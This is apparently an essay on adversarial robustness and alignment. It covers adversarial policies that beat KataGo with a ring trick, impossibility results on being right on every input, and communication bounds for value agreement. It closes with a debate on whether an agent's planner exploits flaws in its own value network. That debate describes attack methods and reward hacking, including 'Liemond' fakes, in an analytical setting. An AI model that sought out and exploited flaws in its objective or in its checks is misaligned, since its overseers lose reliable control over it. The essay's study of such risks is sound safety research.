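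Networks also differ in whether a person would notice an attack on them. *Adversarial Alignment* (Linsley, Feng and colleagues, 2023) measured the smallest change that fooled each of 283 networks and compared its location with the parts of the picture that people rely on. More accurate networks needed larger changes, but those changes fell less on features that matter to people, such as an animal's face. *Beyond Adversarial Robustness* (Feng, Linsley and colleagues, 2025) reported the same trade-off and a partial remedy, training networks to use the features that people use. The location of the change matters when a person checks a machine's work, because she will probably notice damage to a monkey's face but may miss a change to the leaves behind it.

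### Champions with a weakness that beginners can avoid

Perhaps networks are easy to fool only at tasks where they have barely caught up with people. The board game Go is a good test of this idea, because the best programs have been far stronger than any human for years. Two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to beat KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program. The adversary had no access to KataGo's parameters, but it could query KataGo's output for any position, and it trained against a copy of KataGo that was not updated. This training took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary then won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo playing well above the level of the best human players.

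The adversarial program loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often detects its mistake just one move before it loses the ring. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from the game records and won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

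Giving KataGo more time to think made it harder to fool, but the adversary still won most games. Before each move, KataGo explores possible continuations, and the number of positions it explores is called visits. It lost about 97% of games to the adversary with 4,096 visits, 82% with a million, and 72% with ten million. Ten million visits is about 2,400 times the first setting and takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. More thinking probably didn't help more because KataGo uses the same network to judge the positions it explores. If the network rates a doomed ring as safe, exploring more positions with that ring won't help until the search reaches the capture.

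KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the trick to its training, and the original adversary soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested whether this and two other defences would hold against new attacks:

- Against a version of KataGo from May 2024 that had studied many examples, a new adversary won 56% of games.
- The researchers put another version through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a winning trick and KataGo learned to counter it. The final adversary won 42% of games.
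- They also built a program around a different kind of network, in case the original design was to blame. An adversary won 78% of games against it.

The defenders used 65,536 visits per move in all three tests, and the adversaries still won with variations on the ring. More search did help against some attacks. One adversary won 81% of games against the program from the nine rounds when the program used 512 visits, but only 4% when the program used 4,096.

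These tests did not put people and machines on equal terms. Nobody has trained an adversary through many games against a frozen copy of a human Go player, so we don't know what tricks it would find. The adversary's losses to amateurs show only that the trick it learned against a machine doesn't transfer to people. The nearest human equivalent is Dezfouli and colleagues' experiment, in which an adversary practised on a model that imitated people and then steered real people fairly well.

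People can defend against variations on the ring more easily than programs can, and this difference is hard to blame on the tests. The variations look much alike to people, and it is easy to explain to a beginner how to defend against them. The program from the nine rounds had seen many rings and still lost to the next one. Tseng and colleagues call a program "human robust" if nobody can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a human would avoid, and none of their defended programs met this standard. Like Nim's failure with grammar, this looks like a gap in competence. It also shows that great skill at a task doesn't guarantee even human-level robustness at it.

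### Dai's small region of sensible behaviour

People's advantage over KataGo may only reflect the inputs we have tested them on. Dai at first thought human flaws were like software bugs, which appear in rare cases. In 2018, the comparison with machine learning made him suspect that people behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of possible inputs and badly all around it. If he is right, people seem reliable mainly because everyday life rarely takes them outside that region.

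An AI safety researcher replied that the analogy between people and machines is weaker than it seems. Our quick judgements about values may well go badly wrong in unfamiliar surroundings, but we can also reason explicitly, which should let us notice when there is a problem. Explicit reasoning has worked well far outside the conditions in which it evolved, for example in calculating satellite orbits. Adversarial images, by contrast, fool networks even though they closely resemble the pictures the networks trained on.

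Dai partly agreed, but he thought reasoning is often wrong in the short or even medium run. He expected the cross-check between instinct and reasoning to protect people from other people much of the time, but to fail against a far more powerful search for ways to fool them. He suggested that Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults might be cases where human effort alone was enough to defeat the cross-check.

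The evidence supports parts of both views. People do much better than networks on altered pictures that are close to familiar ones, as the researcher said. But we can infer little from this about people's values in strange situations, which were Dai's concern. The political conversations in "Inputs that change human choices and beliefs" suggest that adversarial inputs can also work through people's reasoning, since the persuaders who made more factual claims changed people's minds more.

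KataGo's search is meant to correct its network's initial judgments, but it can fail because it relies on the same network. A check helps most when it makes different mistakes from what it checks. Human instinct and reasoning probably differ from each other more than KataGo's search differs from its network. Still, a person reasons from what she has seen and remembers, and someone who controls these can mislead her instincts and her reasoning at once. Nobody has measured how large Dai's region is, and experiments so far have tested only a few places near its middle.

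### Two conclusions from one monkey

Guo and colleagues found that a monkey's visual neurons are about as easy to disturb as units in adversarially trained networks, which led to an online discussion in 2022. One participant argued that the human cortex has much the same structure everywhere, so our concept of "good" is probably about as robust as our concept of "dog", and a machine could develop a concept of "good" at least as robust as ours. But the participant added that someone could arrange a person's surroundings to excite the "virtue detector" in his brain as strongly as possible, and the result would seem wonderful to him but not particularly virtuous to anyone else. The participant concluded that robust value alignment is "so hard, it doesn't even work on humans". Another asked whether the same reasoning implied that alignment is "actually kinda easy", and the first replied that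 this might be right.

Both conclusions go well beyond the data, which cover the responses of visual neurons but not the monkey's decisions. Applying them to human values requires assuming that values are as easy to disturb as these neurons because the cortex looks similar throughout. Guo and colleagues' comparison with networks counts against this assumption. Adversarial training makes a network's units roughly ten times less sensitive without changing its structure, so similar structure is a poor guide to robustness.

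The optimistic conclusion also assumes that human-level robustness is good enough and that a machine with equally steady units would behave as well as a person. The pessimistic conclusion assumes that disturbing a few neurons would change what someone does. It also counts a person as misaligned if a powerful adversary could corrupt them, which presupposes the every-input standard. The monkey results can't show whether we should accept that standard.

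The first participant also asked what would happen if the optimizer had to satisfy the typical member of a group of 100 people. Perhaps each person's particular flaws would average out. This question is more useful than either conclusion, because much of our trust in people depends on the answer.

### What we trust people with

According to the argument from human fallibility, we rightly trust some people even though they fail on some inputs. But we rarely trust anyone with everything. A bank may let a clerk approve payments of up to 10,000 euros, require a second signature for larger ones, and have auditors check the books every year. The clerk may deserve that trust, but her good record doesn't show that she would be safe with sole control of the bank, no auditors, and a professional fraudster calling her every day. She earned that record with limited power, under supervision, and while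 facing few determined adversaries.

The second signature helps because the two clerks have different weaknesses. Suppose a certain kind of forged invoice fools one clerk in a hundred. If the clerks' mistakes are independent, it gets past both once in 10,000 times. If the second clerk were an exact copy of the first, with the same memories and information, the forgery would still get past both once in a hundred times.

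Real people fall between these extremes. Almost everyone sees the lines with arrowheads as unequal, and the wording of the disease problem sways people in many countries. But people differ in their experience and suspicions, and the manipulations in the reward tasks worked much better on some participants than on others. Copies of one AI model share all its weaknesses, although they may respond differently if they have different instructions or if their answers are partly random.

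Using different models may help less than we would hope. Several Go programs from separate developers, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, have the same weakness as KataGo. The adversary trained only against KataGo won just 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, but human players who understood the trick could adapt it and beat both. The programs learned in similar ways, mainly by playing against themselves, which Tseng and colleagues think is a likely cause of the shared weakness.

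### The same failure rate at a larger scale

Suppose that a person and a machine each fail on one decision in a million, and that the failures are independent. Someone who makes 10,000 important decisions in a career has the following chance of at least one failure:

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 1\%$$

Suppose a person and a machine each fail about once in a million decisions. A person who makes about 10,000 decisions has a 99% chance of never failing, but a machine that makes a billion will fail about 1,000 times. To have the same 99% chance of never failing, the machine would need a failure rate of about one in 100 billion, which is 100,000 times lower than the person's.

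If a machine and the people it replaces both fail at one decision in a million, then a machine that makes a billion decisions will fail about 1,000 times, as will 100,000 people who make 10,000 decisions each. If the harm from each failure is small and separate from the rest, the machine is no more dangerous than the people, and it would be unfair to demand a lower failure rate just because it does more work.

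Identical copies of a program do not fail independently, as different people can. Suppose each trick has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working on any one clerk. One trick tried on 100,000 clerks will fool about 100 of them, and the others may raise the alarm. If the odds are the same for 100,000 identical copies of a program, the average number fooled is also 100, but each trick fools either all of the copies or none. A bank might survive 100 bad payments every year and still collapse if 100,000 went out in one afternoon.

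The fraudster can also improve his odds by rehearsing on his own copy, where nobody sees him fail. If he tests 5,000 tricks, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of working, he has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one that works. He can then use it on every copy in service until somebody notices. If he rehearsed on clerks, they would remember him and talk to one another.

We trust flawed people every day, which is a good reason to reject the claim that nobody should trust a system with any flaws. If a machine has the same flaws as a person and works under the same conditions, refusing it the same trust would be unequal treatment. But people work with limited power, under supervision by others with different weaknesses, and against adversaries who can't rehearse in private. For a machine that works without these conditions, being as robust as a person may not be enough.

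## Whether any finite mind could be right on every input

A machine with only two states can be right on infinitely many inputs. Suppose it has to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. It starts in a state labelled "even" and reads the string one symbol at a time, switching to the other state at every 1 and staying in the same state at every 0. When the string ends, the label of its current state is its answer. This answer is correct for the empty string and stays correct after each new symbol, so it is correct for strings of any length, including any that an adversary chooses.

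Being finite doesn't by itself prevent a mind from being right on every input, though some tasks do require unlimited memory. Suppose a machine has to decide whether a string has as many 0s as 1s. If it has a fixed number of states, two runs of 0s with different lengths, say five and nine, must leave it in the same state. If five 1s then follow each run, the machine gives the same answer for both strings, although only the first is balanced. But the task requires unlimited memory only if strings can be arbitrarily long. For strings of up to a million symbols, 21 bits are enough.

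Whether a finite mind could be right on every input depends on what it has to be right about and how it learns it. A program that pays a bank's invoices may accept many forgeries, but if its last step blocks every payment above 10,000 euros, no forgery can get a larger payment through. This simple safety property holds on every input, and "Weaker standards and what each would let through" discusses standards of this kind. The every-input standard requires much more, because a system would have to match everything in its base objective, which might include most of what people care about.

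### What a hundred examples leave open

Training gives a system examples rather than the rule behind them. Suppose a system has to judge whether requests are acceptable using ten yes/no features, such as whether the request involves money and whether a child is asking. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible inputs, and a developer labels 100 of them. The other 924 could each be a yes or a no, so 2⁹²⁴ rules (about 10²⁷⁸) fit the 100 labels. On any unlabelled input, half of these rules give yes and half give no, so if all the rules were equally likely, the system could only guess.

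Of course, the rules that people care about are not equally likely, and most have some regularity. But how much it helps to assume a simple rule depends on how the remaining candidates differ from one another. Here are two assumptions that each leave exactly 1,024 candidates:

- The answer is yes if an even number of certain features are present, and the system doesn't know which features count. Ten examples settle this, one for each input with a single feature. The system is then right on all 1,024 inputs after seeing fewer than 1% of them.
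- The answer is yes on every input except one, and the system doesn't know which. After 100 random examples, the chance of having seen the exception is still below 10%. In the worst case, the system needs 1,023 examples.

Any two of the even-number rules disagree on 512 inputs, so a random example has a good chance of exposing a wrong one. A random example is much less likely to expose a wrong single-exception rule, because any two of those disagree on only two inputs. A learned objective that differs from the base objective in one rare situation is like a single-exception rule. A preference for short rules may not exclude such an objective, since naming the exception takes only ten bits.

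*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) examines learning to be right on every input within a certain distance of the ones a system normally meets. It proves that for any learning algorithm that uses a reasonable number of examples (one that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input), there is some rule the algorithm will have trouble learning this well. That rule can differ between algorithms, so the result doesn't show that any particular rule, such as one that captures human values, is too hard for every algorithm.

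Children face the same problem because no parent can label every situation, yet most grow up to agree with other people on what is acceptable far more often than chance. They must start with or acquire assumptions that fill in the gaps, and a machine with different assumptions could fill them in differently. The counting argument also doesn't establish how much the errors matter. If only three of the 924 unlabelled inputs could lead to serious harm, a developer who knows which three can label them too.

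### How much a mind would have to store

Even if a teacher labeled every input, the system would still have to store the answers. With 60 yes/no features there are 2⁶⁰ possible inputs, and if the answers follow no pattern, the system has to store one bit for each. That is about 144 petabytes, or 144 million gigabytes, even though each input contains less information than eight characters of ordinary text.

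No encoding gets around this in general. A memory of b bits has 2ᵇ states, so it can represent at most 2ᵇ different rules. There are 2 to the power 2⁶⁰ yes/no rules for 60-bit inputs, so some of them need the full 2⁶⁰ bits. By the same count, fewer than one rule in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. A mind whose memory is more than ten bits short of 2⁶⁰ therefore has to get some inputs wrong under almost every rule. The even-number rule is a rare exception, since its table for 60-bit inputs has 2⁶⁰ entries but two states can reproduce all of them.

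Human values can't be an arbitrary table of this size. A person's values depend on a finite brain, which developed from a genome of about three billion letters (less than a gigabyte, at two bits per letter) and a finite amount of experience. If the reference answer is what she would conclude after calm reflection, a description of her and how she reflects is enough to generate every reference answer. That description might be enormous, but it would not need a separate entry for every situation she could face.

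Ana would also need to know the relevant facts, many of which are outside her head. She could not have inferred the hidden loan from anything she already knew. A finite mind will always lack some facts, but under the 2019 definition, lacking them makes it mistaken about the world without changing its objective.

Dai suspected that our values are more or less random outside familiar situations. If so, a machine might need a nearly perfect copy of someone's brain, quirks included, to reproduce her reactions to completely alien situations. But Dai also thought that we shouldn't treat those reactions as what she really wants, and if he is right, a machine loses nothing of value by failing to reproduce them.

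Even if human values have a short description, a machine may not be able to find it. A modern cipher can turn a 128-bit key into a practically endless series of outputs that look random. Anyone with the key can calculate all of them, but no known practical method recovers the key from the outputs. Human values are surely less well hidden, since people work out one another's wishes every day. Still, a system that could store those values perfectly might learn only something close to them, which Hubinger and colleagues call approximate alignment. The storage argument doesn't show how harmful the remaining differences would be.

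### A sequence that always does the opposite

So far the right answers have stayed fixed while the mind tried to learn them. An adversary can do more by choosing them in response to the mind. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument for this in 1963, as an objection to the idea of a perfect rule for learning from experience. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) gives a short version in terms of computer programs.

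Let p be any program that reads a finite string of 0s and 1s and always finishes with a guess about the next symbol. The adversary builds a sequence as follows:

$$x_1 = 1 - p(\text{empty string}), \qquad x_2 = 1 - p(x_1), \qquad x_3 = 1 - p(x_1x_2), \qquad \dots$$

At each step, the adversary runs the predictor p on everything written so far and then writes the opposite of p's guess, so p is wrong every time. Yet a program only a few lines longer than p can generate the whole sequence, by running p and reversing each guess.

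For example, suppose a predictor guesses whichever symbol has been more common so far, and guesses 0 if there is a tie. It first guesses 0, so the adversary writes 1. Now 1 is more common, so the predictor guesses 1, and the adversary writes 0. That produces a tie, and the cycle repeats. The resulting sequence, 101010..., is easy to continue, but this predictor gets every symbol wrong. A predictor that recognizes alternation would get this sequence right, but there is another sequence on which it would be wrong at every step.

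Guessing at random doesn't help much. The adversary can estimate which symbol the predictor is less likely to guess and write that one. Legg shows that the predictor then does no better than a coin toss.

A milder goal is to predict every sequence that some program of at most n bits can generate. Legg proves that this is possible, in the sense that the predictor eventually stops making mistakes. It runs all the programs of that length side by side and copies one whose output matches the sequence so far. It has to know in advance how many of them go on producing output forever, so that it doesn't wait for programs that have stalled. This predictor is only slightly longer than n bits, and none can be much shorter, because the sequence that defeats a short predictor comes from a program that is almost as short. A mind that can learn every pattern up to some level of complexity must therefore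 be about that complex itself. (Simple minds can still learn some very complex sequences. If a million random digits are followed by endless 0s, a program that always guesses 0 will be right from then on.)

The adversary in this argument must be able to run the predictor, so it needs a full copy, including the contents of its memory, and about as much computing power. This is realistic if someone has stolen a program's parameters, but nobody has such a copy of a person. Dezfouli and colleagues' model of human players was very rough, and the adversary that relied on it could not steer every choice.

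Any mind that has to reply yes or no will be wrong if it is asked, "Is your answer to this question no?" If it replies yes, it is wrong because its answer was not no, and if it replies no, it is wrong because its answer was no. So no mind limited to yes and no can literally be right on every question. But this error puts nobody in danger, and a mind that can decline to answer avoids it.

The diagonal argument proves that some predictions must fail, but it doesn't establish how much harm those failures would do. A forecaster who has been wrong a thousand times in a row can stop betting, and her goals may be good throughout. Declining to act isn't always safe, though. A doctor who refuses to choose a treatment leaves the patient untreated, so an adversary who could make every option turn out badly, including delay, could do real harm.

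### Errors close to almost every point

The arguments about storage and prediction show that errors must exist somewhere. Those errors might not matter if hardly anyone could reach them, but in spaces with very many dimensions, even rare errors can be close to almost every input.

In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) chose a task simple enough to analyse mathematically. Each input is a list of 500 numbers, treated as a point in 500-dimensional space. Half the points lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. The researchers trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes on another 20 million test points. An automatic search still found errors on the spheres. The nearest error it found to a random point on the inner sphere was 0.18 away on average, while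 two random points on that sphere are typically about 1.4 apart.

In high dimensions, errors can be rare and still be close to almost every input. If all the errors lie in a cap around the North Pole of an ordinary globe and cover 1% of its surface, the cap reaches down to a latitude of about 78 degrees, so most places are far from it. On a sphere in 500 dimensions, almost the entire surface is close to the equator, wherever one puts the poles. A cap with 1% of the surface therefore reaches down to about 6 degrees, and nearly every point is close to it. A cap keeps the errors as far as possible from everything else, so errors in any other pattern covering the same area are even closer.

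If a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most roughly

$$d \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(1−μ) is the number of standard deviations that a bell curve exceeds with probability μ. The table gives some values.

| Share of points misclassified | Distance in 500 dimensions | Distance in 50,000 dimensions |
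|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17 | 0.017 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.21 | 0.021 |

Making errors 10,000 times rarer only about doubles the distance. The formula doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so it would apply equally to a person sorting the same points.

But the theorem applies only to classifiers that already make some errors, and a classifier can avoid errors on this task. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) points out that a robust classifier for the two spheres is easy to write, because it only needs to measure each point's distance from the centre. A cutoff of 1.15 classifies every point on both spheres correctly. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a specially designed network that classified every point correctly. When they trained the same design on only a million points, most of its 500 coefficients were wrong, yet it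 made no mistakes on 20 million random test points.

A more worrying result came from starting this network at a perfect solution. As training continued, its average score kept improving, but within 1,000 steps the search could find errors again. The network could represent the perfect rule, but training for average performance led it away from that rule.

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proves a related result that doesn't require the classifier to make any errors. If the classifier assigns at most half of all possible images to a class, and the members of that class are spread out enough, nearly all of them are either misclassified or close to an image with a different label.

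However, a classifier that gives two similar inputs different labels is not necessarily wrong. Changing any one symbol in a string of 0s and 1s switches the number of 1s between even and odd, so every string is one change away from a string with the opposite answer. The two-state machine still gets them all right. Similarly, an image classifier might be correct to change its answer at the point where a picture of a dog actually becomes a picture of something else.

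The result also depends heavily on how spread out the class is. For images whose values lie between 0 and 1, the share of the class that is misclassified or within a distance ε of another label is at least

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

Here U is the highest density of the class, compared with an even spread over all possible images. If the class were spread evenly, U would be 1, and at a distance of ε = 1 the share would be at least 99.97%. But real photographs are bunched together, which makes U larger. Suppose pictures of dogs filled a region half as wide as the full range in each of the 3,072 directions in which a CIFAR10 picture can vary. U would then be at least 2³⁰⁷², and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 18. A change of that size, spread evenly over the picture, shifts every colour value by about 85 levels out of 255, which is an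 obvious change. Shafahi and colleagues themselves argue that the main cause of vulnerability is how the data are distributed, not the number of dimensions.

Other evidence suggests that natural images leave room for better classifiers. For a standard collection of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the images, yet the average image was 6.59 from the nearest error. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance was only 1.3. The geometry of the digits would therefore allow a classifier with a similar error rate whose errors were about five times as far away.

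Salvatore and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a different way. In their simplified model, a region that extends in nearly all 3,072 directions lies about 7 from a random image, while one that extends in only a few lies about 22 away. If networks are fragile because the images they accept as cats form a region of the first kind, the fault is in what they have learned, and a better mind could avoid it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the sphere result probably doesn't by itself explain adversarial examples in practice.

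This reply works only for natural images, and an attacker can use other kinds. Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, proved a bound that covers all possible images (this is not the Dai who wrote about human safety problems). By their formula, if a class contains at most half of all possible 224-by-224-pixel colour images, at least 99% of its members can be moved out of the class by changing no more than 633 of an image's 150,528 colour values.

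They apply this to people as well. In their example, a person in a room names whatever appears on a screen, or leaves it unnamed, while a computer records her answers so that the same image always gets the same one. This makes her a classifier in the mathematical sense. If she leaves at least half of all possible images unnamed because they look like static, then almost every image she would name is within 633 changes of one she wouldn't.

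Here "almost every image" means almost every possible image, and most possible images look nothing like photographs. The changes may also be clearly visible, and the right response may be to decline to name the altered image. So the bound limits how stable anyone's answers can be over all possible images, but it doesn't imply that small changes to photographs make people wrong. None of these theorems distinguishes minor errors, such as mistaking a cat for a lynx, from dangerous ones, such as mistaking a pedestrian for a shadow.

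### How much people and machines would have to tell each other

Machines that are to pursue what people value also have to find out what that is. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, a revised version of *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), calculates how much communication this takes at the least. The model has four main quantities:

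- M is the number of tasks. For each task, a function scores every possible state of the world from 0 to 1. One task might be to keep a patient's records private, for example, with a higher score for states in which fewer people see them.
- N is the number of agents, who can be people or AI systems. They start with different beliefs about what state the world is in, and they revise these beliefs as they exchange messages.
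- ε is how far apart they may remain. On each task, the scores that any two agents expect on average must end up within ε of each other.
- δ is the chance of failure that they accept.

Nayebi proves that, for some tasks and starting beliefs, any method of communication needs a number of bits that grows at least as fast as

$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

The logarithm appears because specifying a number between 0 and 1 to within a thousandth means choosing among roughly a thousand possibilities, which takes about ten bits. The factor M appears because in the worst case the tasks are unrelated, so discussing one doesn't help with the next. The factor N² comes from adding up the communication each pair of agents needs. With more than two agents, this may overcount, because one message to the whole group can inform many pairs at once.

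The bound applies to people as much as to machines because, in the proof, every agent reasons perfectly, has unlimited computing power and receives every message without errors. Two people would need to exchange as many bits as a person and a machine. Nayebi accepts that real people and AI systems are not like this, and argues that their limitations would only make agreement harder. Many married couples trust each other with their lives without having talked through every question on which they might differ.

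The size of the bound depends almost entirely on M. For two agents, 1,000 tasks and an ε of one thousandth, it is about 40,000 bits, or roughly 800 words of plain text, apart from a constant factor that the proof leaves open. If every combination of 60 yes/no features needed its own value judgement, M would be 2⁶⁰, and the agents could never finish. Whether human values are compressible therefore matters as much here as it does for the storage problem. The bound is also for the worst starting beliefs, whereas a system trained on a large amount of human writing starts with much in common with us. Nayebi recommends settling on a small set of objectives that people can agree on instead of trying to encode all human values.

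The paper also proves that ideal agents can always reach agreement if they exchange enough messages, so the result concerns the resources agreement requires, not whether it is possible. Agents with limited computing power may take far longer. In one example, with two agents, a single task and very loose tolerances (ε and δ are both one half), the upper limit on the number of steps has more than ten trillion digits. But this limit applies to one particular method and doesn't rule out faster ones, and two people can usually get within half a point of each other on a scale from 0 to 1 by talking.

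Agreement in this sense is also much weaker than the every-input standard, since it concerns averages. Suppose one agent scores an outcome 0 and the other scores it 1, and both give it a 1 in 200 chance of happening. If they agree about everything else, their expected scores differ by 0.005, so with an ε of 0.01 they count as aligned, even though they would want opposite things if the outcome occurred.

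Agents who learn about each other only by drawing random samples can take a long time to discover disagreements about rare states. If a state comes up once in a million samples, they will need about a million samples to notice that they disagree about it. Nayebi constructs cases in which this number grows exponentially with the number of possible states, and concludes that some reward hacking is inevitable in large state spaces and that overseers should concentrate on the states where errors would do the most harm. To do this, overseers need some idea of which states those are. But if they can work out what a dangerous state would look like, they can ask about it directly, without waiting for it to turn up in a sample.

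## Who or what would find the bad inputs

A bad input does no harm until a system receives it, so the risk depends on how likely something is to find the input as well as on whether it exists. Suppose a system fails on one input in a trillion. If it receives a billion random inputs a year, it has about a 0.1% chance of failing during that year. If someone instead searches for the failure, and each attempt rules out half of the remaining inputs, forty attempts are enough, because halving a trillion forty times leaves about one. The system falls equally far short of the every-input standard in both cases, but only the search makes a failure likely.

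Real searches rarely get such good clues, though many get some, as the pixel-by-pixel attacks on image classifiers do.

At least five things could bring a bad input to a system:

- Chance: an ordinary situation happens to be one that the system gets wrong.
- Outside attackers: people look for failures on purpose.
- Training: the learning algorithm strengthens whatever scores well, including behaviour that scores well only because the scoring is wrong.
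- Other AI systems: one system may gain something by exploiting another's mistakes.
- The agent's own planning: an agent that compares many plans and picks the one with the highest score may pick one that it has badly overrated.

Making failures half as common halves the risk from chance. It would add only one attempt to the forty-step search.

Training can act as a search for bad inputs when developers use a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate an output. If the reward model overrates certain outputs, the system in training will learn to produce them. A participant in one online discussion described how this might correct itself as human raters mark down the overrated outputs and developers retrain the reward model on the new ratings. After enough rounds, the reward model might become reliable. But this works only if the raters recognize the bad outputs. A participant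 in another discussion worried that people asked to judge arbitrary situations could encounter inputs on which their own values fail.

The concern about other AI systems applies to plans in which a helper system trains or checks the main one. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates popular plans of this kind by how able and motivated the main system would be to exploit its helper. The ratings, which are subjective and date from 2023, put every plan at some risk or more, and many at high risk.

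Researchers disagree most about whether an agent's planning alone can find the flaws in its values. If it can, keeping attackers away will not make the agent safe.

### The planner as adversary

In an online discussion about whether safety properties must withstand a search for flaws, the original poster accepted that ChatGPT's must, since some users try to make it misbehave. The poster did not see why the same should hold for a powerful system that nobody is attacking. The poster argued that there is no "malicious ghost" looking for weaknesses, and that if a system wants to break its own safety properties, its developers have already made a serious mistake elsewhere.

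One participant, the main defender of robustness in the discussion, replied that the planning part of the agent does the attacking. The defender's example is an agent made of three networks. One proposes actions, another predicts what each action would lead to, and a third, the value network, scores the predicted outcomes. The agent searches through many sequences of actions and carries out the best-scoring one. If the value network gives a very high score to some outcome that people would hate, the search will tend to find it, because a high score is what it looks for. (The defender exempted the language models of the time, which had no planning module.)

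This doesn't require malice. Another participant compared it to a tabletop game in which the players notice that, under the rules, bread, garlic and a weak healing potion combine into a huge explosion. They use it to kill every enemy at once, which spoils the battles their host had planned, though they have nothing against the host.

An opponent of this view, quoting Alex Turner in support, answered that the agent uses the planner as a tool for its own purposes. People build on methods that have worked before, rather than considering every conceivable plan and accepting whichever impresses them most. They would not pay someone to write the most convincing-looking plan possible and then carry it out.

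Most of the exchange concerned an agent that has learned to value diamonds. It judges correctly in ordinary circumstances, but its value network also gives high scores to "Liemonds", the defender's name for fakes that the network cannot distinguish from diamonds. Liemonds are much easier to make in quantity, so a plan to make them can score many times as high as any plan to make real diamonds.

The opponent asked why the agent would think of making Liemonds. During training it was rewarded for real diamonds, which strengthened thoughts like studying geology or going to a jeweller. It never made a Liemond, so nothing strengthened thoughts about how to make one. Diamonds and Liemonds also come from different processes, so an agent trying to make diamonds might fail but would not produce Liemonds by accident. The agent would gladly accept a Liemond if someone handed it one, but that does not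 give it a reason to look for one.

The defender replied that a capable agent can think of plans that nobody has ever rewarded. If it can think of opening a printing shop to make money, it can also think of printing counterfeit notes. A person who values saving lives may come to support freezing people's heads so that a computer can later run their minds, even though everyone she has saved so far had a body. Blocking some of the bad plans doesn't help much, because a good searcher will look for the rest, even if the developers have blocked 995 out of 1,000.

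The opponent's argument is persuasive for an agent that mostly repeats what worked, and weaker for one that invents new plans. But an agent that can think of new plans may not search for the one that scores highest, and the defender's argument works only if it does.

The two did agree about one design, in which the agent gives each possible course of events h a probability that rises exponentially with its value U(h), draws one at random, and takes the action it contains:

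$$P(h) = \frac{e^{U(h)/T}}{\sum_{h'} e^{U(h')/T}}$$

The number T sets how strongly high values dominate. Suppose T is 1, a million possible courses of events produce real diamonds, each with a value of 10, and one produces Liemonds, with a value of 30. The Liemond course has e²⁰ (about 485 million) times the weight of each diamond course, so the agent draws it 99.8% of the time. The opponent granted that an agent like this needs a value function without such flaws, but thought that nobody could or should build a competent agent this way. The defender answered that some kinds of world model allow the calculation without listing every possibility, and saw no reason why a practical planner's shortcuts would leave out the bad plans.

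### What picking the best of many plans does to errors

How much pressure a search puts on a flawed score depends on how many plans it compares and on what the errors look like. Suppose each plan's score is its true value plus an error:

$$S_i = V_i + E_i$$

If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve centred on 0, any single plan is as likely to look too bad as too good. The largest error then averages 1.54 standard deviations among 10 plans, 3.24 among 1,000, and 4.86 among a million. If all the plans are equally good, the agent always picks the one with the largest error, so its choice looks better than it is. The gap widens as the agent considers more plans. This is called the optimizer's curse.

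The curse is mild when the errors follow a bell curve. If the true values vary as much as the errors do, half of the winning plan's apparent advantage is real. The winner among a million plans falls short of its score, but it is still much better than the winner among ten.

Heavy-tailed errors are much worse. On a bell curve, an error of 8 standard deviations is about 50 billion times rarer than one of 4. The table compares the bell curve with a heavy-tailed distribution that has the same standard deviation, but in which doubling a large error makes it only about eight times rarer. All figures are averages in standard deviations.

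| Plans compared | Largest error, bell curve | Largest error, heavy tail | True value of the winner above the average plan, bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.67 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 13.9 | 2.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 155 | 3.44 |

With ten plans, the two kinds of error are hard to tell apart. With a million, the heavy-tailed errors outweigh the real differences between plans, and the winner's true value is only about 0.03 standard deviations above average. The agent would have done almost as well picking a plan at random, and much better comparing only ten.

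The Liemond plan is a heavy-tailed error, since it scores many times as high as any honest plan. When a person chooses a holiday, her errors are distributed more like a bell curve. She may overrate a hotel because the photographs were taken on a sunny day, but she won't rate it a thousand times better than the next one.

Treating errors as independent is a simplification, because similar plans usually share errors. A million variants of one plan may contain only a few hundred separate chances of a large mistake. But a search that keeps moving toward higher-scoring plans can reach a large error in far fewer attempts than random sampling.

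One known remedy is to discount high scores, and more heavily when the estimate is less reliable. If the true values and the errors in the table both follow bell curves with the same spread, cutting each plan's apparent advantage in half gives an unbiased estimate of its real advantage. But the agent has to know how the true values and the errors are distributed. If it is wrong about this for a few plans, a wide search will tend to select those plans.

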